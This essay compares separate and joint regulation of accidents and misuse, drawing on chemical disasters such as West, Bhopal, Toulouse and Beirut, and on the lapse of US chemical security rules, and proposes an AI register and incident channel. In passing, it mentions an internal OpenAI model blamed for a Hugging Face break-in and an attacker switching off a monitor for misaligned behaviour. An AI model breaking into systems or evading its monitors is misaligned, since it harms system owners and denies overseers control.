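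The nuclear field started from a wider separation. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes how governments handled nuclear safety and nuclear security separately in negotiations and treaties. One reason was that the United States could share safety technology with other countries more easily than security methods, which might expose its own weaknesses. Negotiators also had to define their terms carefully, since Chinese (*anquan*) and Russian (*bezopasnost*) each have one word for both safety and security. The IAEA has since encouraged the two communities to work together more.

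Much of that work concerns what specialists call the interface, where a safety measure affects security or the reverse. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted a rule on it for power reactors in 2009. Before making a change, an operator must check whether a change to the plant could harm security, or a change to security arrangements could harm safety. If so, it must tell the relevant staff and take compensating measures. The commission already regulated reactor safety and security under separate rules, which it kept when it added this requirement.

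### Arguments for joining and their limits

The argument that the same people are harmed is strongest for emergency planning. Gagliardi (2012), in *Harmonization of Safety and Security Aspects in Critical Installations of “Seveso”-Type*, describes a 2011 Italian law on critical energy and transport sites that requires operators' security plans to apply the Seveso rules on emergency plans and domino effects. The prefect, a local official, is responsible for both the external emergency plan and the site's protection. Gagliardi argues that this makes sense because accidents and attacks can lead to only a few kinds of event. Similarly, according to the Bavarian study, the usual catch basins, scrubbers, fire crews and public warnings are sufficient in principle for both accidents and attacks.

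However, knowing who would be harmed does little to prevent the harm. A frayed cable and an arsonist endanger the depot's neighbours equally, but repairing the cable won't stop the arsonist. The victims can also differ, because a bomber may take the fertiliser to another city. Gagliardi also cautions that the aftermath of a terrorist attack is harder to anticipate, so existing emergency plans may need changes.

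A single register would make it harder to overlook a site. At the Texas depot, officials would see all forty and a half tons, loose or bagged, in one entry. They would also have less need to compare databases, a process President Obama ordered agencies to improve in 2013.

But anything omitted from a joint register loses protection against both accidents and misuse. In 2015 it emerged that a US Army laboratory at Dugway, Utah, had been shipping live anthrax bacteria for years, believing it had killed them. Dead samples do not count as select agents, so neither the biosafety rules nor the security rules were applied to the shipments. A joint register may also carry over thresholds that suit only one purpose. Germany's ordinance uses Seveso's quantities, which are far too high to cover the smaller stocks that would interest a bomb-maker. Setting two thresholds for each entry, one for accidents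 and one for misuse, would fix this.

A measure that reduces the risk of either accidents or misuse can increase the risk of the other. In 2010 INSAG, a group that advises the IAEA on nuclear safety, warned that barriers meant to delay intruders can also slow accident responders and staff trying to get out. If one inspector demands a locked door and another demands an escape route, the operator may follow the most recent inspector's demand and neglect the other's. A single regulator could require a door that opens only from the inside.

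This is a good reason for the two sides to consult each other, but a weaker reason to merge them. The American interface rule solves much of the problem by adding one duty, although it probably works better because one commission oversees both sides. Merging might even hide some conflicts, because if the director of a joint office cares mostly about terrorists, there may be nobody left to argue for the escape route.

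Companies would also prefer to answer one set of questions. VTT, a Finnish research institute, lists activities that Seveso plants could combine, including risk assessment, incident reporting, emergency planning and managing changes. The Cologne list allows an operator to fit security into its existing safety management system instead of running a second one.

Yet German companies still complain of being asked too many different questions. The chemical industry association VCI argued in 2022 that KAS-51 was not properly aligned with the statutes, and that nobody had made clear how the methods of safety engineering and cybersecurity fit together. In the talk *Cybersicherheit* (2024), Thust, an employee of the chemical company Evonik, points out that all plants under the accident ordinance also fall under workplace safety law, which has its own inspections for both safety and security. A trade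 press article, Valve World Expo's *The "cybersecurity licence"*, adds that authorities in different German states judge the same company manuals differently. These are interested parties, but their complaints are specific, and they suggest that companies can still face different sets of questions under one law.

### Why AI rules should name both dangers

Qi and colleagues make the best-known case for covering safety and security together in AI. They want AI risk management to include both explicitly, because people who use one word for both can easily leave something out. An academic who calls for "AI safety" regulation may assume it covers attacks, while the official who drafts it may assume it does not.

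Medical devices show how this can happen. American manufacturers already had to manage the risks of their devices under a general quality rule, but the Food and Drug Administration still had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure they considered cybersecurity, and Congress passed a law on it in 2022. Qi and colleagues found a similar imbalance in a 2023 technical report on a language model, which used the word "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, none of them about AI security. Counting words is a crude method, but the device example is a real problem for a full merger, because manufacturers overlooked hackers even though their general duty to manage risk covered them in theory.

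They also give a mathematical reason for keeping two analyses. Let $L(x)$ be the harm a model does when it receives the request $x$. An accident analyst mostly wants to know the average harm over ordinary requests, $\mathbb{E}[L(x)]$, while a misuse analyst wants to know the worst harm an attacker could cause by choosing the request, $\max_x L(x)$.

If the regulators for accidents and misuse never spoke to each other, they might not notice that reducing one risk can increase the other. Suppose one request in a million causes 1,000 units of harm, and one in a thousand causes a small error worth 1 unit. The average harm is 0.001 + 0.001 = 0.002 units per request, but an attacker who finds the dangerous request can cause 1,000 units every time. The developer then trains the model to resist attacks, which removes the dangerous request but triples the number of small errors. The worst case falls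 from 1,000 to 1, while the average rises to 0.003. The numbers are invented, but Qi and colleagues cite studies in which adversarial training, which hardens a model against manipulated inputs, made it less accurate on normal ones.

Later work keeps much of this position. Lin and colleagues agree that security is often a precondition for safety. Under their unified framework, the same monitoring would cover both malfunctions and signs of a break-in, and mixed teams would handle incidents. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) goes further by classifying attacks on AI systems and harmful content in one scheme, which runs from data collection to incident response. Cisco sells security products, and classifying risks does not create legal duties, but a common vocabulary would be useful for a joint register.

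### A shared core for AI

A shared core would require chemical regulators to combine their separate lists for accidents and misuse. The main AI laws already use one list and one office for both, so AI regulators could keep their list but would have to ask for two separate analyses, which those laws mostly leave to the companies.

The register would list each model that could cause large harm, including models that a developer uses only internally. Each entry would record who holds the model's weights, who can use it, which tools and outside systems it can reach, and which hazardous capabilities testers have found. The register would have separate thresholds for misuse and accidents. A small model that is unusually good at designing pathogens might exceed only the misuse threshold. An agent with access to a bank's payment system might exceed the accident threshold even if it could not provide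 any information useful to a criminal. Regulators would probably base the first thresholds on computing power and a few capability tests, then revise them as they learned more.

Developers would report harm and near misses through the incident channel without first having to determine whether they were accidental or deliberate. They would state which model was involved, what it did, what damage followed and whether the danger was continuing. They could add a suspected cause and correct it later. Both the accident team and the misuse team would see the report immediately.

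If accidents and misuse had separate reporting channels, OpenAI might have reported the Hugging Face break-in to the misuse office alone, and told the accident office only when it changed its mind about the cause. Factory control systems pose the same problem, which may be why *Cyber security*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, counts both accidental events and deliberate attacks as threats to them. A reporting form that does not depend on intent would also still work if, as some critics argue, accident and misuse are the wrong categories.

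The accident team would test each model on ordinary work, and the misuse team would have skilled people attack it. As in Gebhard and Richter's scheme, each team would use the other's results. If the misuse team found that an attacker could switch off the monitor that watches for misaligned behaviour, the accident team could no longer rely on that monitor. Before changing an important safeguard, a developer would have to test how the change affects the risks of both accidents and misuse, as American reactor operators must consider both safety and security before they alter a plant.

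This arrangement would cost more than a single assessment, and the two teams would need separate budgets so that work on one danger didn't use up the money for the other. The law would also have to name someone to decide when the teams disagree, for instance when a new filter stops most attackers but makes the model give more patients the wrong dose.

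## Do separate regimes leave hazards uncovered? Ammonium nitrate and the lapse of US security rules

The explosion at West, Texas, is the best-known American example of a hazard that both accident and misuse rules missed. On the evening of 17 April 2013, a fire broke out at the West Fertilizer Company, which stored and blended fertiliser and sold it to local farmers. The fire detonated about 30 tons of ammonium nitrate. The explosion killed 15 people, 12 of them emergency responders, and injured more than 260. It damaged more than 150 buildings, including a nursing home, an apartment complex and three schools that were empty at that hour.

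*West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016), the final report by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), examines five sets of federal rules on dangerous chemicals that might have applied to the company. None of them led anyone to fix how the company stored its ammonium nitrate. The separation of accident rules from misuse rules explains some of this failure, but less than it first seems to.

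### The accident rules at West

OSHA's 1971 storage rule was the only federal accident rule with specific requirements for storing the fertiliser. It allowed wooden bins if the wood was "protected against impregnation" by ammonium nitrate, and it required sprinklers only for bagged stocks above 2,500 tons. The company's bins were plywood. OSHA later cited the company for leaving the wood untreated, among other violations, and it agreed to pay penalties without admitting guilt. But the CSB thinks the disaster might have happened with treated bins too, because coated wood still burns. It concluded that the wood probably helped the fire spread and contaminated the fertiliser, which made it easier to detonate.

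Many people in the fertiliser trade did not know that the rule applied to them. It was part of a standard called "Explosives and Blasting Agents", and in 1997 the Fertilizer Institute, a trade association, wrongly told EPA that the rule did not cover companies that handled no explosives. OSHA encouraged the mistake in 2007 when it proposed, according to GAO, to "clarify" that it intended the storage requirements for ammonium nitrate that would be used in explosives.

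OSHA had last inspected the site in 1985, when it fined the company $30 over its ammonia storage. The owners who took over in 2004 seem to have corrected faults once an inspector pointed them out. When EPA cited them for not renewing their risk plan, for example, they hired an insurance company to write a full one. A single visit from someone who knew the storage rule might therefore have led them to follow it.

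OSHA's main accident programme, PSM, did not cover ammonium nitrate. OSHA had decided to include reactive chemicals rated 3 or 4 on a fire-safety scale. Ammonium nitrate was rated 3 but was not on the final list, and OSHA officials told GAO that they could find no document explaining why. In the late 1990s, staff drafted a proposal to add it, but OSHA dropped the proposal because of "resource constraints and other priorities".

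Adding ammonium nitrate to the PSM list would not have brought the West facility under the rules, because PSM exempted retailers. OSHA counted any business as a retailer if it earned more than half its income from direct sales to end users, and the West facility sold mainly to farmers. The facility also held 34,000 pounds of anhydrous ammonia, another fertiliser. That was more than three times the PSM threshold, but it was exempt for the same reason.

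EPA's programme, RMP, did cover the ammonia. The company's 2011 plan covered toxic leaks, equipment failure and earthquakes, but not fire or explosion. When EPA inspected the site in 2006, it too looked only at the ammonia. EPA had left ammonium nitrate fertiliser off its list in 1994 because the fertiliser was neither toxic nor flammable, and because EPA had no good way yet to estimate how an unstable substance would affect the neighbours. The explosion damaged the ammonia tanks, and CSB warns that a stronger blast could have released their contents into the town. A plan for the whole site, rather than one chemical, would probably have covered what stood next to the tanks.

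OSHA and EPA wrote these lists in the early 1990s, more than a decade before CFATS, so the split between accident and misuse rules cannot have caused the omission. The split may have made the omission easier to tolerate once another department was collecting reports on ammonium nitrate.

### Who knew what was in the bins

Under the right-to-know law of 1986, the company reported its ammonia every year to the state, the county's emergency planning committee and the local fire department. It reported its ammonium nitrate only for 2012. The state and the fire department should therefore have had a written figure for the ammonium nitrate before the explosion.

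The county still left the site out of its emergency plan. Its planning committee thought an exemption for fertiliser sold at retail applied, and said the state had confirmed this. But the exemption did not remove the duty to plan for ammonia, and EPA did not think it covered ingredients that a company blended on site. The company was not on the attendance list for any committee meeting in over 21 years. Two months before the explosion, a nearby school evacuated its pupils because of a fire at the site, where the company was burning pallets and brush without having told the school.

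Federal agencies did not routinely receive the reports that companies sent to states. OSHA told GAO that without them it had no means of identifying ammonium nitrate sites, which was one reason it could not plan inspections. GAO compared three lists of such sites in Texas, from the right-to-know law, the state chemist's register and CFATS. It found 189 sites in all, of which only 17 were on all three lists and 52 had reported to the Department of Homeland Security.

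Some of these differences were legitimate, because each list had its own criteria. After the explosion, Homeland Security wrote to 106 other sites in Texas that seemed to have broken the reporting rule, and many replied that they held no ammonium nitrate or did not meet the criteria. By August 2013, 1,345 sites across the country had reported ammonium nitrate under CFATS, but GAO could not work out how many more should have done so.

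### 1,350 times the threshold, or 60, or none

The West company had not reported to Homeland Security at all. Days after the explosion, Reuters reported that it had held 1,350 times the amount of ammonium nitrate that would normally trigger the department's oversight. The figure comes from the company's report to the state, which gave 270 tons, or 540,000 pounds, and from a CFATS threshold of 400 pounds:

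$$\frac{540{,}000}{400} = 1{,}350$$

But the 400-pound threshold applied to the grade of ammonium nitrate more common in explosives. The threshold for fertiliser was 2,000 pounds, which reduces the multiple to 270. CSB used a lower estimate of the stock, at most 120,000 pounds, and put it at 60 times the threshold. The two estimates may differ because facilities report the largest amount on site at any time in the previous year on the state form.

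Even 60 may be too high. CFATS was aimed at theft, so it counted only fertiliser in transport packaging, such as bulk bags or tank cars. The company kept its fertiliser loose in bins, and if it had none in packaging, the amount that counted was zero.

CSB says the company was supposed to report, and the company did file a late report after hearing that it had broken the rule. Homeland Security officials were less sure. They told GAO that they had not visited after the explosion and did not know how the company had stored its fertiliser.

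The blast also overturned a railcar loaded with ammonium nitrate. If the car counted as packaging, which seems likely, its load alone could have put the company over the threshold. But once workers had emptied the car into the wooden bins, the company might not have had to report to the department, even though the fire risk would have been greater.

It is hard to say what a report would have achieved. CSB suggests that a security inspector might have noticed the storage conditions and prompted a change. That is possible, but only about one in thirteen sites that reported under CFATS ended up in the programme, and its inspectors were there to check things like fences and visitor controls. They had no particular reason to ask what the bins were made of.

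### What a joint regime would have fixed

The table sorts the failures at West by whether joining accident and misuse rules would have prevented them.

| Failure | Would joining the rules have fixed it? |
|---|---|
| The storage rule allowed treated wood and did not require sprinklers for loose fertiliser | No |
| PSM exempted retailers | No |
| The county left the site out of its emergency plan | No |
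| PSM and RMP did not list ammonium nitrate | Perhaps |
| OSHA had not inspected since 1985 | Perhaps, with a shared register of sites |
| Homeland Security received no report | Probably, if one form went to every agency |
| Federal agencies did not receive the state's inventory | Yes, with a shared register |
| CFATS ignored loose fertiliser | Yes, if the entry also had an accident threshold |

The absence of ammonium nitrate from the PSM and RMP lists is the hardest gap to judge. If Congress had put EPA in charge of both accidents and attacks in 2003, as two Senate bills proposed, any EPA list of chemicals that interest terrorists would almost certainly have included ammonium nitrate, which was used in the Oklahoma City bombing. EPA might then have asked what the same stock would do in a fire.

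But Homeland Security had much the same opportunity in 2007. It listed explosive-grade ammonium nitrate for both theft and release on site, and fertiliser-grade only for theft. So officials who consider both dangers can still miss one.

A shared register would probably have helped OSHA more. In 2012, about 2,200 OSHA and state inspectors reached about 80,000 employers, or 1 per cent of the 8 million covered. Visiting all 1,345 known ammonium nitrate sites would have taken less than 2 per cent of a year's inspections, so the lack of a list does seem to have been a real obstacle. Another was a clause in OSHA's annual budget law that bars it from planned safety inspections of very small companies in industries with low injury rates. The clause may have covered 60 of the 1,345 sites.

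Other countries' rules suggest that an accident regime alone could have dealt with West. Canada requires a risk assessment and an emergency plan for sites with 22 tons or more of ammonium nitrate, and the company had at least 40. German officials told GAO that companies there must divide certain kinds of ammonium nitrate into 28-ton lots separated by concrete walls. But the Seveso Directive would not have applied, because its lower threshold for ordinary ammonium nitrate fertiliser is 1,378 US tons, about five times even the 270 tons the company reported to the state. For a site like West, the level of the accident threshold matters more than whether the same law also covers theft.

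### What changed after the explosion

In August 2013 President Obama issued Executive Order 13650, which covered both chemical safety and chemical security. It set up a working group led by the heads of Homeland Security, EPA and the Department of Labor, which includes OSHA. This was probably the closest the federal government had come to a shared core for chemicals. In selected states, the agencies tested a joint approach in which inspectors shared schedules, trained in each other's rules and passed on possible violations. Three agencies also published joint advice to store ammonium nitrate in buildings that do not burn. An updated version, EPA's *Chemical Advisory*, is on the RMP website.

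Sharing data was of limited use while the lists of covered chemicals stayed the same. Homeland Security and EPA compared their databases to find companies that had failed to report to one of them, but they could not find missing ammonium nitrate sites this way because RMP did not cover ammonium nitrate. In 2014 GAO recommended better data sharing and asked OSHA and EPA to consider covering the chemical, and the agencies agreed.

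The rules changed much less. In 2015 OSHA narrowed the exemption from PSM for retailers. By the industry's count, the change would have brought more than 3,800 of them under PSM because of their ammonia. A federal appeals court threw it out the next year because OSHA had not followed the procedure for making a new rule.

In January 2016 CSB recommended that EPA add ammonium nitrate fertiliser to RMP. EPA left it out of its 2017 amendments and said it planned no immediate action, so CSB closed the recommendation as "unacceptable" (*Recommendations Status Change Summary*, 2019). In 2022, almost ten years after the explosion, EPA called ammonium nitrate a "priority chemical" for a future review of the list. CSB then reopened the recommendation and rated this response acceptable (*Recommendation Status Change Summary*, 2023).

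Accident law still divides oversight of a single site by chemical. In 2026, under EPA's *Approval of Missouri’s Request for Partial Program Delegation of Clean Air Act*, Missouri took over RMP for farm ammonia, while EPA kept it for every other listed chemical. Missouri used about 19 per cent of the country's ammonium nitrate fertiliser in 2012. At a Missouri depot that sells both products, the state could now oversee the ammonia tanks while OSHA oversees the ammonium nitrate bins next to them.

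Security regulation also fell short. In 2007 Congress ordered the Department of Homeland Security to regulate sales of ammonium nitrate. In 2011 the department proposed a rule requiring buyers and sellers to register and be checked against the terrorist watchlist, but it never completed the rule. The register would probably have included the West company as a seller, whether it kept its fertiliser in bags or in a heap, but would not have included information about the bins. The failure counts against the argument, made by supporters of separate regimes, that a dedicated agency protects neglected work, because the department was created to prevent terrorism and ammonium nitrate is one of the best-known ingredients for terrorist bombs.

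### Beirut

The explosion in the port of Beirut on 4 August 2020 killed more than 200 people and injured thousands. About 2,750 tonnes of ammonium nitrate had been in a warehouse there since 2014, when the authorities unloaded it from a ship bound for Mozambique. In the EU, that much technical-grade material would exceed the upper Seveso threshold.

The record suggests that the separation of safety from security did not cause the disaster, since neither safety officials nor the security services left the warehouse to the other. Customs officials wrote to judges several times between 2014 and 2017 to ask for permission to export the material, sell it or give it to the army. State Security, one of Lebanon's security agencies, investigated the warehouse in 2020. Reuters reported that security officials warned the president and the prime minister about two weeks before the explosion. They said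 that the material could destroy the capital if it blew up, and that thieves might use it in an attack.

Officials therefore knew about both dangers and had described them together, but nobody removed the material. They would have learned little from a joint register. Giving one official a clear duty to remove the cargo, and the power to do so, would have been more useful, and an accident law or a security law could have done that equally well. Beirut is a single case, so it cannot show how often separate regimes cause gaps elsewhere, but it does show that a government can fail to control ammonium nitrate even when officials know it poses both dangers.

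### What disappeared with CFATS

When CFATS expired on 28 July 2023, the United States lost its main rules against misuse at chemical plants. CISA told about 3,300 high-risk sites that the regulation no longer bound them, according to Bulk Transporter's *Congress allows Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to expire*. GAO puts the number of sites at about 3,200. CISA had been doing about 160 inspections a month, Quartz reported. The agency cancelled its planned inspections and moved its roughly 100 inspectors to a voluntary programme, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse*.

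Companies and CISA officials told GAO in 2026 that the most serious loss was the vetting of staff and visitors against the terrorist watchlist. CISA had been checking about 300 new names a day, and within months of the lapse it estimated that about 41,000 people had gone unvetted, according to HSToday. Dark Reading's *CISA to Congress* reported an official's estimate that four months of normal screening would probably have found a known or suspected terrorist.

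That estimate is easy to check roughly. At CISA's earlier rate of 13 matches among about 500,000 people, four months of screening at 9,000 names a month would find 36,000 × 13/500,000, or about 0.94 people on average. If matches turn up independently, the chance of finding at least one is

$$1 - e^{-0.94} \approx 0.61$$

So "probably" was barely justified. If companies kept taking on people at the same pace, the 40 months to the end of November 2026 would have produced about nine matches. GAO describes no attack that the lapse made possible, but such attacks were rare even before CFATS, so three years without one are little evidence of whether the risk has grown.

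The voluntary programme, ChemLock, was supposed to fill part of the gap. CISA expanded it after the lapse, but CISA's chemical security staff then fell from 214 to 52 between September 2024 and September 2025. The lapse probably didn't directly cause this fall, which came more than a year after CFATS ended and was part of the 2025 cuts across the federal workforce. But because the law no longer required inspections, CISA could legally cut most of ChemLock's on-site assessments. Company representatives told GAO that they no longer knew whom to call.

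In September 2026 GAO recommended that CISA find a way for companies to have their staff vetted voluntarily. The Department of Homeland Security rejected this on CISA's behalf, citing legal, privacy and resource concerns, and said ChemLock was sufficient. These concerns are reasonable, since someone could lose a job because of a wrong match. But ChemLock cannot check anyone against the watchlist, and CISA officials had called the lack of vetting a significant risk. GAO's website still lists the recommendation as open.

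The lapse also affected information useful for preventing accidents. In 2014 neither OSHA nor EPA required sites to report their ammonium nitrate, so CFATS was the main way for a federal agency to learn who had it. Companies have not had to file CFATS reports since July 2023. A federal accident inspector looking for a national list of ammonium nitrate sites is therefore probably worse off than in 2013, when Homeland Security had a list but did not share it with OSHA.

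### Would a joint law have survived?

When the Senate failed to act and the CFATS security rules expired, the accident rules, PSM and RMP, remained in force because they rest on laws with no expiry date. This is a point in favour of separate regimes. If Congress had put both sets of rules in the 2006 budget law that created CFATS, with the same expiry date, the accident rules might have lapsed too. But if it had instead added security duties to the Clean Air Act, vetting would probably have continued after July 2023.

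A joint law with an expiry date might have been easier to renew, or harder. Firefighters, plant workers and neighbours would all have had a reason to defend it, which would have made it harder for one senator to block. It could also have addressed the complaint about duplicate programmes, since a single register would have removed some of the duplication. According to Quartz, a senator with reservations about CFATS offered to vote for renewal if the Senate also approved his plan to score new programmes for duplication. But a joint law would also have brought in the opponents of accident rules, and every renewal would have given companies and environmental groups another chance to fight over RMP.

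Another expiring security law suggests that a law's expiry date may put it at more risk than its subject does. In October 2026 the long-term renewal of a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats was stuck in the Senate. Rand Paul, who had also held up CFATS, wanted a provision on speech added to it, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). An expiry date gives a determined senator leverage, and a joint law covering both accidents and misuse would have given Paul more of it.

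Restoring a lapsed programme is also harder than keeping one running. Many of the experienced staff have left, and CISA no longer keeps the old CFATS data in a form that GAO could use. Chemical Facility Security News (2026), a specialist blog, expected a stopgap budget to continue some chemical security funding in 2026, but thought most of the money would go to other work, probably immigration enforcement. It called for a new law to authorise chemical security work.

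A shared core could limit the damage from a lapse. Congress could make the register permanent and put an expiry date only on duties it was unsure about. If the security duties then lapsed, companies would still have to report what they held, and accident inspectors could still use the register.

### Registers and thresholds for AI

CFATS did not count loose fertiliser, and AI regulation could leave a similar gap. A regulator concerned only with misuse might reasonably register only the models that customers can use, because a criminal cannot get help from a model he cannot reach. Models that a developer kept for its own research would then be dangerous but uncounted, like the loose fertiliser at West. The model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was a model OpenAI had kept for internal research. A register of AI models should therefore include internal ones, even if some of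 the misuse duties apply only after release.

Multiples of a threshold can mislead in AI as they did at West. A model trained with $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations is at five times the EU's threshold but half of California's, and neither multiple measures how dangerous the model is. Exemptions need scrutiny too. PSM exempted West because of who its customers were, and California's heaviest duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A small company with an unusually capable model could escape those duties because of its revenue, which has little to do with what the model can do.

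AI law mostly covers accidents and misuse together, but it could still produce lists that do not match. Developers may have to report the same incident to the AI Office in Brussels, an emergency office in California and, from January 2027, a financial regulator in New York. Homeland Security officials told GAO that chemical records were hard to match partly because companies gave different agencies different names and addresses. AI developers could easily do the same, for instance by using an internal code name in one report and a product name in another. Regulators could avoid much of this by agreeing on one identifier for each model and automatically sharing the reports they receive.

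EPA could leave ammonium nitrate off its list for decades because no deadline forced it to decide. A list of AI models would become outdated much faster, because AI capabilities change quickly. A law could require the regulator to decide within, say, six months of a serious incident whether to add that type of model or change its threshold, and to publish its reasons. This would prevent a ten-year delay, though the regulator might still decide badly.

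## Can accident and misuse be told apart?

Investigators and their critics still disagree about whether the fire at West was an accident or a crime. Regulating accidents and misuse separately makes such disputes matter more, because the classification can determine which office investigates, who pays and how much the public learns.

Regulating accidents and misuse separately is manageable before any harm occurs. A regulator can require a depot to prepare for bad wiring under one law and for arson under another, without knowing which will happen first. After a fire, someone has to decide whether it was accidental or deliberate, often when most of the evidence has been destroyed.

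### Bhopal and the hose

On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, and the reaction sent the chemical over the city as a toxic gas. Accounts differ on how the water got in. Plant workers and Indian government scientists thought it came from a crew washing out nearby pipes and leaked through valves because nobody had fitted the metal disc that should have sealed off the section. Union Carbide blamed a saboteur. Ashok Kalelkar of Arthur D. Little, a consulting firm the company had hired, argued in 1988 that a disgruntled worker had removed a pressure gauge and attached a hose directly to the tank, probably to spoil the batch rather than kill anyone.

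Kalelkar had some physical evidence. The gauge was missing after the leak, and a pipe on the washing route was dry when investigators drilled into it two months later. But much of his case rested on interviews held long after the event, with people who had reason to fear blame. Union Carbide has never publicly named the worker, and no court has accepted the theory.

Sabotage would also explain only part of the disaster, because a worker with a hose was not responsible for the state of the plant's safety systems. The refrigeration that should have kept the tank cool was off, the scrubber that should have neutralised the gas was on standby, and the flare tower that should have burned it was out of service for repairs.

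Whether the Bhopal gas leak was called an accident or deliberate misuse mattered most for liability. Under an old common-law rule, a company that keeps something dangerous must pay for the damage if it escapes, but can defend itself by showing that a stranger let it out. In a case about a later gas leak in Delhi, India's Supreme Court ruled that hazardous industries could no longer use such defences. Nobody found out how that ruling would have applied to Bhopal, because Union Carbide settled with the Indian government in 1989 for $470 million. In 2010 a court in Bhopal found seven former managers and staff of Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary guilty of causing death by negligence.

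The label also affected the investigation. India's federal criminal police took charge of the evidence, and Union Carbide complained that its own team could not at first interview the operators. The company released its full account of events more than three years after the leak.

### Toulouse, ten days after September 11

The AZF fertiliser plant in Toulouse exploded on 21 September 2001 and killed 31 people. Within days, the local prosecutor said it was 99 per cent certain to have been an accident, though nobody yet knew the cause. In October the environment minister said terrorism remained possible, and newspapers reported that the police were interested in a temporary worker who had died in the blast. Investigators never found evidence that he had attacked the plant.

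The court's experts eventually favoured a chemical explanation. The warehouse that exploded held about 300 tonnes of reject ammonium nitrate. Another part of the site made a chlorine compound for swimming pools, and the experts concluded that a worker had tipped sweepings containing some of it onto the nitrate shortly before the explosion. Damp nitrate and this compound can react to form an unstable explosive. The plant's operator, Grande Paroisse, a subsidiary of the oil company Total, disputed this.

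A criminal court acquitted the company and the plant's manager in 2009 because it found failings but could not link those failings to the explosion with certainty. An appeal court convicted both in 2012. France's highest court annulled that verdict in 2015 over doubts about one judge's impartiality. A second appeal court convicted them again in 2017, and the conviction became final in December 2019, more than 18 years after the explosion. The courts ultimately attributed the explosion to a chemical accident and found the company and the manager negligent.

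If the prosecutor had treated the explosion as terrorism, specialist magistrates in Paris would probably have taken over the case, and the manager might have been a witness instead of a defendant. But much of the response went ahead without a verdict. Grande Paroisse agreed within weeks to compensate victims. Environment inspectors published a report in October 2001. The EU amended the Seveso Directive in 2003, including by adding the low threshold for reject ammonium nitrate. Legislators did not need to know who or what had caused the explosion to see that the warehouse held too much ammonium nitrate too close to a city.

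### West: arson by elimination

At West, law enforcement controlled the site for about four weeks. CSB found that this limited its access and delayed its evidence-gathering, chemical testing and interviews. In May 2013 officials called the cause "undetermined", but The Texas Tribune (2013) reported that they still considered the case a criminal matter because they could not rule out arson. When CSB published its final report in January 2016, three explanations remained open: faulty wiring, a short circuit in an electric golf cart, and arson.

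Four months later the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) announced that somebody had set the fire on purpose. ATF's *Reward Notice* reports that the agency "eliminated" every viable accidental and natural explanation after more than 400 interviews and extensive laboratory tests. An ATF agent told reporters, "This was a criminal act", but gave no specifics or motive (Texas Public Radio, 2016).

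Elimination is weak evidence if the list of accidents might be incomplete. Suppose that, of 100 fires like the one at West, 35 start in the wiring, 25 in a golf cart, 20 through some accident nobody thinks of, and 20 through arson. Investigators who rule out the wiring and the cart are left with 20 unexplained accidents and 20 arsons, so the probability of arson is

$$\frac{20}{20+20} = 0.5$$

That is well above the original 20 per cent but far from proof. For this reason NFPA 921, the standard American guide to fire investigation, rejects a finding of arson that rests only on eliminating other causes. ATF may have better evidence that it is saving for a trial, but it has not published any.

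The dispute has changed little since. Nobody had been arrested by the fifth anniversary (Insurance Journal, *Still No Arrest 5 Years After Texas Fertilizer Plant Explosion*, 2018), and ATF restated its finding on the tenth anniversary. In *West Fertilizer* (2023), Jordan Barab called the finding unscientific and said that fire investigation experts had widely condemned it. Barab was a senior OSHA official at the time of the explosion, so he is not neutral, but his complaint about the method is sound. On the public evidence, the three explanations CSB left open are still the best summary.

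DTN's *West Fire 'A Criminal Act'* (2016) reports that after the arson finding, the state fire marshal's office said it would refer all questions to ATF to avoid compromising the case. The finding mattered less for compensation. Lawyers for many of the families said it did not change their civil claims. The company had only $1 million of insurance, against insured losses of about $230 million, and it filed for bankruptcy, so victims could not have expected much from it whether the fire was an accident or arson.

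Even proof of arson would not establish what the arsonist intended. The agent in charge told The Texas Tribune (2016) that ATF did not know the intent because it had not talked to whoever did it. Authorities said it was not terrorism, according to ABA Journal's *Fertilizer plant explosion and fire that killed 15 in Texas*. Someone could have deliberately set fire to some seed without knowing that the fertiliser next door could explode, in which case the explosion would be, in a sense, an accident.

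American aviation law has a sensible procedure for this uncertainty. The National Transportation Safety Board leads the investigation of a plane crash by default. If the Attorney General, after consulting the board's chairman, finds that the circumstances reasonably indicate an intentional crime, the FBI takes priority. Safety investigators can therefore start work at once, before anyone has proved the cause. A similar rule for chemical plants would probably have given CSB better access at West.

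### When "accident" sounds like an excuse

Some writers on AI think accident and misuse are the wrong categories, even if investigators can tell them apart. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argue that both terms direct attention to the last step before the harm, when a person abused the technology or a system failed. They add a "structural" perspective, which covers how a technology changes the incentives around it and how those incentives affect the people who build it.

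Their best example is the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Commentators first blamed its vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the woman early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, and that engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. Less pressure would have helped more than better engineers, who might have made a small difference.

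Zwetsloot and Dafoe also discuss harms that involve neither a failure nor a malicious actor. If AI helped one country find another's hidden nuclear missiles, the second country might feel it had to fire first in a crisis. Replacing any single engineer or general with a more careful one would leave most of that risk in place.

An incident law can do little about the missile example, because there is no incident to report until it is far too late. It could do more about the Uber crash, because a good accident regime already examines the decisions that led to an accident as well as its immediate cause. That is why, since 1996, the EU has required companies covered by its Seveso rules to show how they manage safety. By asking who had approved switching off the brake, and why, an inspector would have found the pressure on the engineers without needing a third category.

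In *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, David Krueger (2023) objects to using either word for existential risk ("x-risk"), the danger that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. He argues that "accident" makes such a disaster sound unforeseeable and so excuses developers who should have known better. He also finds "misuse" misleading, because it suggests a supervillain and almost nobody wants to destroy the world. He expects the harm to come from people who accept some risk to everybody in return for a large benefit to themselves.

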